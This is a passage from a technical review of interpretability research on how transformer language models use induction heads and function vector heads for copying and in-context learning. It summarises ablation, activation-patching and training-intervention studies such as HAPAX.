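2. Put this vector into a prompt with a different word in place of the name. Run the layers in the window and save the vector at the final position.
3. Put the final vector into a fresh run of the second prompt at the end of the window, and let the model finish.

Only windows in the second half of the model produced the right person, and the longest ones came close to full recovery. Two groups of layers contributed most, one around layer 20 and the other near the end, with a weaker region around layer 24. In a separate test, blocking attention to the name in eight layers at a time also did the most damage in those two groups.

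This experiment covered only single-token names in four of the prompts. Other tokens could not attend to the name, and He and colleagues left out examples where this restriction alone made the model give a wrong name. The late layers are therefore enough only when the model can copy the name without help from the surrounding words.

To see what those words contribute, the researchers blocked every later token except the final one from attending to the name. The model then often failed to copy the exact name, in two ways.

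In the friend prompt and one with a name hidden in a list of objects, the model often gave a wrong name or no name. Asked to find the person among an apple, a mouse, Nobel and a flute, it answered "Mouse". The final position's attention to the name had fallen sharply in the late layers. When He and colleagues restored that attention to its normal values, almost all the answers referred to the right person, so the model had failed at selecting the source.

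In the other three prompts, attention to the name changed little, and the model usually identified the right person but did not always use the prompt's wording. For example, it selected the right source but wrote "J. R. R. Tolkien" when the prompt had only "Tolkien". By contrast, when the signals that guide GPT-2's name movers are reversed, they copy accurately from the wrong source.

The surrounding words rarely helped by storing a copy of the name. When the final position could attend to those words but not to the name itself, almost every answer was wrong. Adding "a physicist" after "Einstein" produced more correct answers, but most answers were still wrong. Adding "a human" hardly helped.

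The surrounding words seem to help the final position attend to the name. In the friend and list prompts, letting these words attend to the name only in layers 5 and 6 substantially increased exact copying. The late layers can transfer a name by themselves, but in some prompts they don't select it reliably unless other tokens have attended to it first.

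## Learning a task from examples in the prompt

A model can answer a question about a document by copying from it. Few-shot prompts are harder to explain this way, because the right answer often isn't in them. Suppose a prompt lists "Spain: Madrid", "Japan: Tokyo" and "Egypt: Cairo" and ends with "France:". An induction head that matches the last colon with the earlier ones would attend to the three capitals and raise their logits, but all three are wrong. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls such tasks abstractive, and calls tasks whose answer is in the prompt extractive.

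Few-shot accuracy is the main test of the broad reading of claim (b), that induction heads produce most in-context learning. The 2022 study did not measure it for any of its six arguments.

### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Todd and colleagues looked for heads whose output carries the task itself, such as "give the capital". They used activation patching:

1. Give the model many prompts with ten correct examples of one task, and average each head's output at the last token.
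2. Write similar prompts with the answers shuffled. One might list "Spain: Cairo", "Japan: Madrid" and "Egypt: Tokyo" before "France:".
3. Run a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output at the last token with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

For one prompt, the function vector score of a head $h$ is

$$\text{FV}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\; a_h := \bar{a}_h) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

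Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ is the right answer, $a_h$ is the head's output and $\bar{a}_h$ is its average over the correct prompts. If the patch raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.30 to 0.35, the score is 0.05. The researchers then average this score over prompts and tasks. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the highest-scoring head averages about 0.053.

Averaging in the first step separates the task from its examples. In a single prompt, a head's output may reflect the particular capitals in that prompt. Averaging over many prompts with different countries weakens these details and leaves what the prompts have in common.

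The function vector for a task is the sum of the top heads' averages. In GPT-J, 10 of the 448 heads are enough. Todd and colleagues added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. The table shows average accuracy over six tasks, counting only items that the model gets right after ten correct examples. A score of 100% would therefore mean full recovery.

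| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples and vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The columns without examples are the stricter test, because a shuffled list of countries and capitals still shows that the answer should be a capital. This helps explain why accuracy starts so much higher with shuffled examples. For a few tasks, including synonyms and the sentiment of film reviews, the vector had little effect on GPT-J without examples.

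The vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J continues "If you ever travel to Italy, you have to visit" with the city of Florence, but adding the country-to-capital vector changes the continuation to Rome. Across many countries, the vector raised the share of continuations that named the capital from 23.2% to 70.4%.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found much the same thing without picking out heads. Their prompts used arrows, as in "France → Paris". They ended a list of examples with an unrelated query, "Plum →", saved the residual stream vector at that last arrow, and put it into a prompt that contained only a new query and an arrow. On 18 tasks, this short prompt reached about 80% to 90% of few-shot accuracy with the vector and only 10% to 20% without it.

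Hendel and colleagues also gave the model examples of picking the last item in a list, but inserted a vector from the task of picking the first. The model gave the first item 78% of the time. So from that layer onwards, the model relies mainly on its summary of the task and hardly uses the examples. The researchers tested only simple tasks with one-token answers, and they don't explain how the model forms the summary. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still describes this process as poorly understood, and conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples.

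### Whether the vector is a blend of copied answers

Function vectors could still be a product of copying. The top ten heads in GPT-J attend mostly to the answers in the examples, which is where an induction head at the last colon would attend. Three of the ten also have fairly high prefix-matching scores, of 0.31, 0.49 and 0.56. If a head copies capitals, its average output over many prompts is a blend of capitals, and that alone might make later layers produce one. When Todd and colleagues multiplied the country-to-capital vector by the unembedding matrix, the top five tokens were the capitals "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid".

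They tested this by building substitute vectors that reproduced only the top 100 tokens of each function vector. For capitals, the substitute reached 58% accuracy without examples, compared with 83% for the original, though the result varied a lot between runs. For antonyms, it reached 5%, compared with 48%. A blend of likely answers may therefore account for much of the capitals task but very little of the antonym task.

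Antonyms also show that the vector can't simply shift one word's meaning to another's. If adding a vector $v$ turned "hot" into "cold", adding it again would have to turn "cold" back into "hot", so $2v$ would be zero. The vector must trigger a computation that depends on the word. That computation probably happens in later layers, because adding the vector near the end of the model has much less effect.

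For some tasks, researchers can add and subtract function vectors to make a vector for a new task. After ten examples, GPT-J names the capital of the last country in a list only 32% of the time. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "capital of the first country", added the one for "copy the last country" and subtracted the one for "copy the first country". With the resulting vector, the model named the right capital 60% of the time. The same method failed for antonyms, with 7% accuracy, and in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 it did worse than ordinary examples on capitals too. Where the method works, choosing a word from the prompt and transforming it appear to be partly separate operations.

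These findings fit claim (c), that attention mainly moves information, better than they fit a claim about copying tokens. The heads move a description of the task to the last position, and later layers perform the task. But Todd and colleagues searched only among attention heads, so they couldn't measure how much MLP layers contribute to the description.

### Removing induction heads and sparing function vector heads

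Induction heads and function vector heads both attend to earlier answers, so an ablation meant for one kind can easily affect the other. Yin and Steinhardt addressed this problem in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, which compares the two kinds in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters on 45 tasks. They used 26 tasks to score function vector heads and the other 19 to test what happens without them.

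Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the models, the top 2% by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score have no heads in common, and in the rest they share 5% to 15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, the top function vector heads are at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the top induction heads rank about as high for function vector score.

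Because of this correlation, an experiment that removes many induction heads may also remove function vector heads, and the experimenter may blame the resulting damage on the loss of induction. For example, in a model with 1,024 heads, a function vector head at the 92nd percentile for induction score ranks about 82nd. Removing the top 2% of heads by that score (about 20) leaves it in place, but removing the top 10% (about 102) includes it.

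Yin and Steinhardt therefore used ablation with exclusion, in which they removed heads of one kind but skipped the top 2% of the other kind. Without exclusion, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, though less than removing function vector heads. With exclusion, most of the effect of removing induction heads disappeared, and in models above 1 billion parameters it lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The two kinds had similar effects in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened with model size.

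The comparison somewhat favors function vector heads, even on new tasks, because it measures few-shot accuracy and these heads are chosen for making right answers more likely in few-shot prompts. Induction heads are chosen for attending to the right place in random tokens. The result for induction heads is more informative, because the way they were chosen didn't guarantee that they would matter so little. However, that result applies only to induction heads with low function vector scores. For a head that scores high on both, exclusion can't show which of its two behaviors the model needs.

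Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter more than the other kind for the token-loss difference, but only in models above 345 million parameters, and the gap was smaller in larger models. In the smallest models, neither kind mattered much more than random heads. Therefore, only the few-shot accuracy results count against claim (b), and only against its broad reading.

### Function vector heads that began as induction heads

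The correlation between induction scores and function vector scores may come from how the heads develop. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads initially had induction scores as high as those of ordinary induction heads, but those scores fell as their function vector scores rose. They saw no head change from a function vector head into an induction head.

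Yin and Steinhardt suggest that models first learn induction as an early version of the function vector mechanism, then replace it with something more effective. Another possibility is that these heads keep doing induction alongside their new function, and their induction scores fall only because their attention is spread over more uses. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because function vector heads with low induction scores are important too. However, some function vector heads never had high induction scores, which doesn't fit the first explanation.

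Few-shot accuracy starts to improve when induction heads form, long before function vector heads are strong. So early in training, induction heads may account for some of the few-shot learning that function vector heads account for later. Timing alone can't establish this, or whether induction heads have to form first.

### The case for induction heads

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

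In the main tasks, the model sorts short sequences under made-up labels. In the repetition task, "X H X H" is "Foo" because it repeats two letters, and "Z E W F" is "Bar". In the word-pair task, a fruit followed by an animal gets one label, and a piece of furniture followed by a profession gets another. A harder version has four labels. The table shows percent accuracy after ten examples for two labels and twenty for four. Guessing would give 50% with two labels and 25% with four.

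| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Top 3%, pattern blocked | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 40.8 | 45.2 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |
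| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 83.3 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 41.3 | 37.4 | 73.1 |

The "pattern blocked" column shows a more targeted test, in which Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. In Llama-3-8B, this caused most of the performance loss that full removal caused, and in InternLM2-20B it caused a larger loss than full removal. The heads therefore matter on these tasks because of where they attend.

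The effect extends to ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B judged whether sentences were subjective, removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores eliminated 63.8% of the improvement from ten examples, while removing random heads eliminated 11.8%.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, saw an even steeper loss on similar letter tasks. When they removed three or more of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the share of patterned sequences that the model recognized fell by about 75 percentage points. This drop overstates the loss of ability. With three heads removed, the model got better at labeling sequences without a pattern, so part of the drop came from a shift towards the other label. With more removed, some of its outputs were broken.

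In *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) studied SpiritLM, a model that can read text aloud. They found that zeroing its top 50 prefix-matching heads removed its ability to learn this task from spoken examples, while zeroing 50 random heads had little effect.

### How the two results fit together

Crosbie and Shutova also measured few-shot accuracy, so the choice between accuracy and the token-loss difference can't explain this conflict. Yin and Steinhardt attribute it to earlier studies removing function vector heads along with induction heads. Removing induction heads looked harmful in their own models too until they used exclusion, which neither Crosbie and Shutova nor Doan and colleagues used.

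The blocking test doesn't rule this out. On the letter tasks, it stopped heads from attending to earlier labels, colons and line breaks. Function vector heads also attend to the answers in the examples, so blocking that attention would disable them as well.

Still, overlap may not be the whole explanation. In Llama-3-8B, the top 1% is only about ten heads, and Yin and Steinhardt found that the highest-ranked induction heads are seldom also the highest-ranked function vector heads. Unless Llama-3-8B is unusual, most of those ten should not be top function vector heads, yet removing them reduced accuracy on the repetition task by more than 30 points.

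The task probably matters too. A model asked to name the capital of France has already learned the answer in training, so the examples only have to show what kind of answer to give. Labels such as "Foo" and "Bar" mean nothing outside the prompt. To use them correctly, the model must find a similar earlier sequence and repeat its label, which is what induction heads do in their looser, "fuzzy" form. Even in Crosbie and Shutova's ordinary tasks, the right label appears among the examples. Induction heads could therefore be essential for copying a new label but nearly dispensable when the examples only prompt a skill the model already has.

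That would reconcile the two results, but it is untested. The obvious experiment is an ablation with exclusion on the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks, which none of these studies included. So far, the evidence favors function vector heads as the main cause of few-shot accuracy on the kind of mixed tasks that Yin and Steinhardt used, but it doesn't show that induction heads play no part in few-shot learning.

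### Models that grow or repeat their layers

How much a model depends on induction heads also varies with how it gets its depth. In October 2026, Kapl and colleagues used the same exclusion to compare an ordinary model with two variants that reuse layers. The grown model starts training with four layers and gains four more at intervals, each time through copies of its middle four layers inserted next to the originals. The copies and originals then train separately. The looped model runs one block of eight layers twice with the same weights.

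Function vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot scores in all three models. But removing larger shares of induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one, both in few-shot scores and in the token-loss difference. With 9% of heads removed, induction heads became more important than function vector heads for predicting tokens late in a text in the grown and looped models.

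Copying layers also copies the heads in them. Kapl and colleagues traced the twelve strongest induction heads in the fully grown model back to four heads in the original four-layer network. Ten of the twelve came from two heads that were doing induction before the first growth step. Six of the top twelve function vector heads likewise came from two ancestors.

The looped model's performance fell more than the ordinary model's when induction heads were missing, even though the two finished training with similar prefix-matching scores. Stronger induction heads therefore can't be the only reason the looped model depends on them more. Each model was trained only once, so part of the difference could be chance. If the difference holds up, the balance between the two kinds of head depends partly on how a model is built.

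### Repetition heads in Llama-3.1-70B

Ablations show whether a head contributes to an answer, but not what it contributes. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, using a task they had also given to people while recording their brain activity. The prompt contains three solved sequences, and the model must complete a fourth with the same pattern. The next item after AAABAAA, for example, is B.

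The researchers found that some of the heads whose outputs most resembled the brain recordings attend to repeated items, such as the A's. They call these repetition heads. They define repetition heads by this attention profile, not by prefix matching, so the results are only indirect evidence about induction heads.

Zeroing the 130 strongest repetition heads in Llama-3.1-70B lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 65.0%. Some later heads represent the pattern, and after the ablation, a classifier trained on their outputs still identified it correctly on every trial. The repetition heads therefore help the model answer, but the later heads don't need them to represent the pattern.

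The classifier was also right on every trial after each of the control ablations, so it may have been too easy a test to reveal partial damage. A finer measure, of how similarly the later heads represented the same items in two question formats, supports the same conclusion. Removing the repetition heads raised it slightly, from 0.401 to 0.427, while removing random heads lowered it by about 0.02. But the loss of accuracy was not unusual for removing so many heads. Removing 130 heads that attend to the odd item out, such as the B, from roughly the same layers lowered accuracy by 15 points.

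Heads with high function vector scores mattered far more. Removing 125 of them from the same model brought accuracy below 25%, the level of guessing among four options. Across 17 models, removing heads in order of this score lowered accuracy by up to 43 percentage points more than removing random heads did, compared with about 11 for repetition heads. Pinier and colleagues computed the scores on the same patterns they used in the ablations, which favors these heads even more than Yin and Steinhardt's procedure did. Even so, their large effect is notable because the answer to this task is always an item already in the prompt.

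## How copying is learned, and training that does not reward it

Ablations show which heads a trained model relies on, but not whether the model had to learn induction before it could learn other tasks from context. Some function vector heads began as induction heads, so induction could be a necessary stage even if it matters less later. Researchers have to change the training to find out.

### Why the circuit appears suddenly

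An induction head is of little use until several parts work at once. *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, from University College London and Google DeepMind, studies these parts with a method called clamping. Clamping fixes some of the model's activations throughout training at the values a working circuit would produce, while the rest of the model learns.

The model had two attention layers and no MLP layers. Each sequence showed images of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then another image of one of the two characters. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to find the matching image and copy its label. At first it guessed between the two labels and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100% as induction heads formed.

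The researchers used clamping to divide the circuit into three parts: the previous-token head, the induction head's matching and its copying. When they supplied perfect previous-token attention from the start, the jump looked much the same. When they supplied everything the first layer does, the jump took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. The loss fell smoothly when the model had to learn only the copying part, and almost smoothly when it had to learn only the matching part. The jump therefore seems to be sudden because the model learns the parts together.

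A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why. Suppose training adjusts three numbers so that their product is 1, with a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent changes $a$ at a rate of

$$(1-abc)\,bc$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the rate is 0.9, about 90 times as high. Each part learns slowly while the others are weak, then all of them speed up together.

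The timing of the jump also depends on the data. The model took longer to learn matching when it had more characters to tell apart, and longer to learn copying when there were more labels, but neither change slowed the learning of the other skill. The researchers suggest that a larger vocabulary may therefore delay induction heads in language models.

The jump doesn't depend on words or images. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy: A Minimalist Benchmark for Studying Transformer Induction*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) used random vectors in place of tokens. Previous-token and induction heads still appeared together as the loss dropped. They then froze the trained model's internal layers and retrained only its input and output layers on the handwritten characters. The model adapted quickly, so the circuit was not specific to the data that produced it.

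In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) derive a sudden change in the previous-token head alone, which they call a "copy head" because it copies a token one position forward. They analyze a single attention head that must output the previous token at every position. Their Bayesian calculation finds the most probable attention pattern given the training data and a preference for small weights. They reduce the possible patterns to mixtures of two, one that attends evenly to all positions and one that attends only to the previous token.

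Attending to one position requires larger weights, but it fits the data better, and this advantage grows with the number of training sequences. With softmax attention, the most probable pattern switches abruptly once that number passes a threshold, which for long sequences of length $L$ grows roughly as

$$P^* \sim L\,(\ln L)^2$$

By this rule, going from 25 tokens to 250 raises the threshold about 29-fold. In the main example, the threshold was about 300 sequences, and networks trained in the usual way switched at about the same point. Without the softmax, the head first learned to attend evenly to the whole text, then gradually shifted to the previous token.

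In the clamping study, the sudden change came from parts learning together, whereas in Lavie and colleagues' work a single part changes suddenly. The results don't directly conflict, because Lavie and colleagues vary the amount of data, while the clamping study follows one model through training. Their theory also covers only one head, which is trained on correct answers at every position rather than on next-token prediction.

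### Chance and the training text

The timing of the jump differs between runs of the same model. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. In one task, the prompt counted from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and the model had to predict 9. Some of the small models never learned this, but every model with 160 or 410 million parameters did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

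For each model that succeeded, the researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first snapshot that solved the task and put them into the snapshot before it. This recovered most of the ability, so the main obstacle had been where the heads attended. But the researchers had chosen the 16 heads for their effect on the same answer, so the test doesn't show how few heads would be enough on a new prompt.

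The effect of size may be compatible with Aoyama and colleagues' finding that size made no significant difference to when prefix-matching scores begin to rise, because the two studies measured different things. A larger model could start forming induction heads at the same time as a smaller one and still be quicker to give the right answer.

Some training texts promote induction heads more than others. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated the influence of each text $z$ on an induction head:

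$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{T} H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

Here $L(z)$ is the model's loss on the text, and $f$ measures how well the head performs induction. The gradients are taken with respect to only the head's own weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A positive value means giving the text more weight in training would strengthen the head.

In Pythia models of up to 160 million parameters, the training texts that most influenced the formation of induction heads were highly repetitive, including LaTeX, XML, program code, database entries and strings of junk such as "AczgAczgAczg". Removing the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form later, and duplicating them made the heads form earlier. Removing or duplicating random texts had no such effect.

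These changes affected when the heads formed much more than their final scores, which were similar. The scores even rose when Chen and colleagues ignored 95% of the training texts during the period when the heads normally form. So the heads don't depend on any small set of texts, presumably because ordinary text contains so much repetition.

Chen and colleagues also found that in-context learning improved when they strengthened induction heads and got worse when they weakened them. They call this direct causal evidence for the link that Olsson and colleagues proposed. But they measured in-context learning with a variant of the token-loss difference, which can improve through better copying alone.

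### A training rule that ignores repeated pairs

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tried to separate copying from other kinds of learning. Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from "hapax legomenon", a linguist's term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves a token out of the loss if the token and the one before it have already appeared as a pair in the same text. The ignored positions are

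$$M = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \ \text{for some } i < j \,\}$$

In the text "Ms Okafor called. Dr Patel called Ms Okafor", each word and the period is one token. The second "called" counts towards the loss because it follows "Patel", while the first followed "Okafor". The second "Ms" also counts, because "called Ms" is a new pair. The second "Okafor" stays in the input but doesn't count towards the loss, because "Ms Okafor" has already occurred.

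Şahin and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters, one with this rule and one without. Of the 41.7 billion training tokens, the rule excluded 13.2 billion, or 31.7%. To check whether losing that much training signal would damage copying anyway, they trained a third model for 5,000 steps and ignored the same number of tokens at random. At that point, the three models completed repeated random sequences with these accuracies:

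| Training | Accuracy on repeated random tokens |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% |
| Same number of tokens ignored at random | 93.5% |
| HAPAX | 13.3% |

The choice of ignored tokens therefore explains the loss of copying. When training ended at 19,900 steps, the HAPAX model's accuracy was still 66% below the ordinary model's. It also did much worse on extractive tasks, whose answers are in the prompt. For example, it picked the first of three words 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model.

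HAPAX withholds the reward for induction and also lets the model lower its loss by predicting that pairs of tokens won't repeat. A token counts towards the loss only if it didn't follow the current token earlier in the text. After a second "Ms", for example, the next token counts only if it isn't "Okafor". This incentive may be why the model got worse at completing repeated passages of ordinary text as training went on. Of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the logit of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model.

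### Abstractive tasks without strong induction heads

The main test used 34 abstractive tasks, such as naming a country's capital, with five worked examples in each prompt. Although the answer to an abstractive task isn't meant to be in the prompt, it sometimes appears among the examples, especially when a task has few possible answers. Şahin and colleagues therefore also used prompts in which no example had the right answer. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

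| Tasks | Ordinary, usual examples | HAPAX, usual examples | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level tasks (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
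| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

With the usual examples, the two models have nearly the same average accuracy. The ordinary model does better on the three sentence-level tasks: sorting news articles by topic, judging sentiment and answering common-sense questions. Without those tasks, the HAPAX model would be slightly ahead, at about 20.4% to 18.8%. The ordinary model's advantage on them seems to come mostly from copying, because its accuracy falls from 39.2% to 4.7% when the answer is kept out of the examples.

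The HAPAX model's lead when the right answer is kept out of the examples may come from a tendency to avoid repeating earlier answers rather than from learning tasks better. In the sentiment task, the answer is either "positive" or "negative". If the right answer is "positive" and none of the examples have it, they must all be labeled "negative", so a model that tends to avoid repeating an earlier answer can be right without judging the sentiment. The results fit this explanation, since keeping the answer out raised the HAPAX model's accuracy on sentiment from 17.4% to 36.8% and cut the ordinary model's from 64.6% to 2.7%.

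The word tasks are better evidence because their answers seldom recur, so excluding repeated answers makes almost no difference. The HAPAX model gave the right past tense 78.2% of the time and the right plural 76.6% of the time, compared with 55.3% and 63.9% for the ordinary model. Avoiding earlier answers may prevent some mistakes, but it can't supply the past tense of a new verb. The model must have learned what kind of answer to give from the examples, or guessed it from the form of the prompt. It did better with five examples than with one in most tasks, so it used them to some extent.

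The HAPAX model also learned abstractive tasks at about the same stage of training as the ordinary one, although its induction heads were few and weak. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, most of them suddenly. In the HAPAX model only one did, and its score rose gradually over 1,800 steps. Function vector heads and concept heads still formed, and removing the function vector heads still hurt performance on abstractive tasks. These results are evidence against the idea that function vector heads form only after a sudden rise in induction, but weak prefix matching could still have helped them form.

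Şahin and colleagues suggest that some prefix matching survives because previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as combining the parts of a word. Later heads can then match the information that previous-token heads copy. To test this, the researchers put the output of an early layer containing a previous-token head into an untrained model. The model's highest prefix-matching score rose slightly, from 0.076 to 0.122, without any training of the later heads.

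### Stricter masking and a larger model

HAPAX still rewards some near copies. For example, "National" with a space before it and "National" without one are different tokens, but the ordinary model gives them similar embeddings. A stricter version treats tokens as the same if their embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.3, which excludes 52.5% of the training tokens. The resulting model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 89% below the ordinary model's.

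The stricter model averaged 10.9% on the abstractive tasks with the usual examples and 12.8% with the answer kept out. Both averages were lower than the ordinary model's, but the stricter model was better at translation (7.9% versus 4.3%) and about as good at naming capitals. The lower averages are hard to interpret because the rule removed over half the training signal, including much that had nothing to do with copying.

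Şahin and colleagues also trained ordinary and HAPAX models with 2.8 billion parameters on 52.4 billion tokens. With the usual examples, the HAPAX model scored 25.2% and the ordinary model 23.0%. With the answer kept out, the scores were 30.3% and 18.4%, and much of that gap comes from the sentence-level tasks. On sentiment alone, the HAPAX model got 86.7% right with the answer kept out, but only 28.8% with the usual examples. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so the 28.8% again suggests that the model avoids labels that have already appeared.

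### What happens to the token-loss difference

The token-loss difference shows a much larger effect than the abstractive tasks do. It jumps early in training in the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model, as Olsson and colleagues saw in 2022, but declines in the HAPAX model. In two further pairs of training runs, the difference peaked at 0.45 nats by step 1,600 in the ordinary models and then stayed near 0.42. In the HAPAX models, it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then went negative. A negative value means the 500th token is harder for the model to predict than the 50th, presumably because later tokens more often complete a repeated pair, which HAPAX discourages the model from predicting.

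Şahin and colleagues then measured the token-loss difference only on texts where no earlier pair predicts the 50th or 500th token. On these texts, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump, and the two models' results were statistically indistinguishable. The difference on ordinary text therefore mainly reflects copying.

The phase change reported in 2022 still supports the claim that induction heads produce most of the improvement measured by the token-loss difference. But the HAPAX models learned abstractive tasks without the jump in that measure, so the jump doesn't mark the start of in-context learning in general. The same objection applies to the causal evidence from Chen and colleagues, who used a similar measure.

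### How far the HAPAX result goes

The main comparison uses one random seed for each kind of training. The two other pairs of runs showed the same pattern, but they used different hardware and numerical precision. The random-masking control covers only the first 5,000 steps, so it doesn't show what effect losing 31.7% of the training signal would have by the end of training.

Absolute accuracy is also low. Both 1-billion-parameter models translate Polish words correctly only about 2% of the time, and even the larger models average at most 30.3% across the 34 tasks. The study therefore doesn't show whether a capable model could work without strong induction heads. It also doesn't show what would happen with no copying at all, because HAPAX only weakens copying.

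Removing copying completely may be difficult. Şahin and colleagues also tried penalizing attention patterns that match prefixes, but the heads shifted their attention to a neighboring position and the model still learned to copy. In a smaller model, they reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3, and the model formed about three times as many induction heads as usual. In both cases, the models kept learning to copy as long as copying lowered the loss.

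### Adding more copying

If more induction led to better in-context learning, extra practice at copying should help. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, using models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained some models on ordinary text mixed with snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. Other models were trained on snippets that repeated the tokens in reverse order, or on a mixture of both kinds. At the start of training, a snippet came before about half of the ordinary texts, and this share fell steadily to zero. Models of the same size used the same amount of compute.

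In the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers and slightly raised their number. Sabry and Belz describe the increase in induction as reliable, but at 1 billion parameters they counted 12 heads with some induction activity in the model trained only on natural text and 6 in the best model trained with snippets. With the reversed snippets, no model developed heads that clearly copied backwards.

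Few-shot accuracy on 14 standard benchmarks was about the same with and without the snippets. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalizing words or choosing one from a list, the largest model did best when trained only on natural text. The snippets also made ordinary text harder to predict, raising perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 14.1 to 14.9 at 1 billion parameters.

The researchers then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, with at least one per layer, and measured how average accuracy changed on the simpler tasks. The figures in brackets show the change after removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

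| Training text | 130 million | 500 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6% (+17.0%) | −14.6% (−4.2%) | −19.5% (−4.0%) |
| With forward copies | −4.9% (+7.3%) | −10.3% (+3.8%) | −14.5% (−2.6%) |
| With reversed copies | −5.3% (+5.3%) | −8.3% (−1.2%) | −12.9% (+0.7%) |
| With both | −19.2% (0.0%) | −12.5% (0.0%) | −8.7% (−4.0%) |

Removing induction heads did the most damage to the models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text produces fewer but more important induction heads, while the snippets produce redundant ones. The evidence is weaker for the 500-million-parameter models, where the gap between removing induction heads and removing random heads was larger for the model trained with forward copies. Many of the tasks also require the model to choose a word from the prompt, so their dependence on induction heads is weak evidence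 about abstractive tasks. Because the snippets replaced some natural text, the models trained on them also got less ordinary training, not just more practice at copying.

A high induction score is therefore a poor guide to how much a model relies on induction, and it can also mislead about how well the model copies.

### Moving copying to the output

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, built models that can copy without converting the copied token back into a logit. They added a component after the last layer that compares the current position with every earlier one and assigns a weight to each. The weight on a position becomes probability for the token there, and the model mixes this with its usual prediction:

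$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{usual}}(v) + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v), \qquad \lambda = c\,(1-s)$$

The usual output layer sets $c$, which controls how much to copy. The new component sets $s$, which reduces copying when no earlier token is suitable. Suppose $c$ is 0.6 and $s$ is 0.5, so $\lambda$ is 0.3. If the usual prediction gives "Okafor" a probability of 0.1 and the copying component gives it 0.9, the final probability is 0.34.

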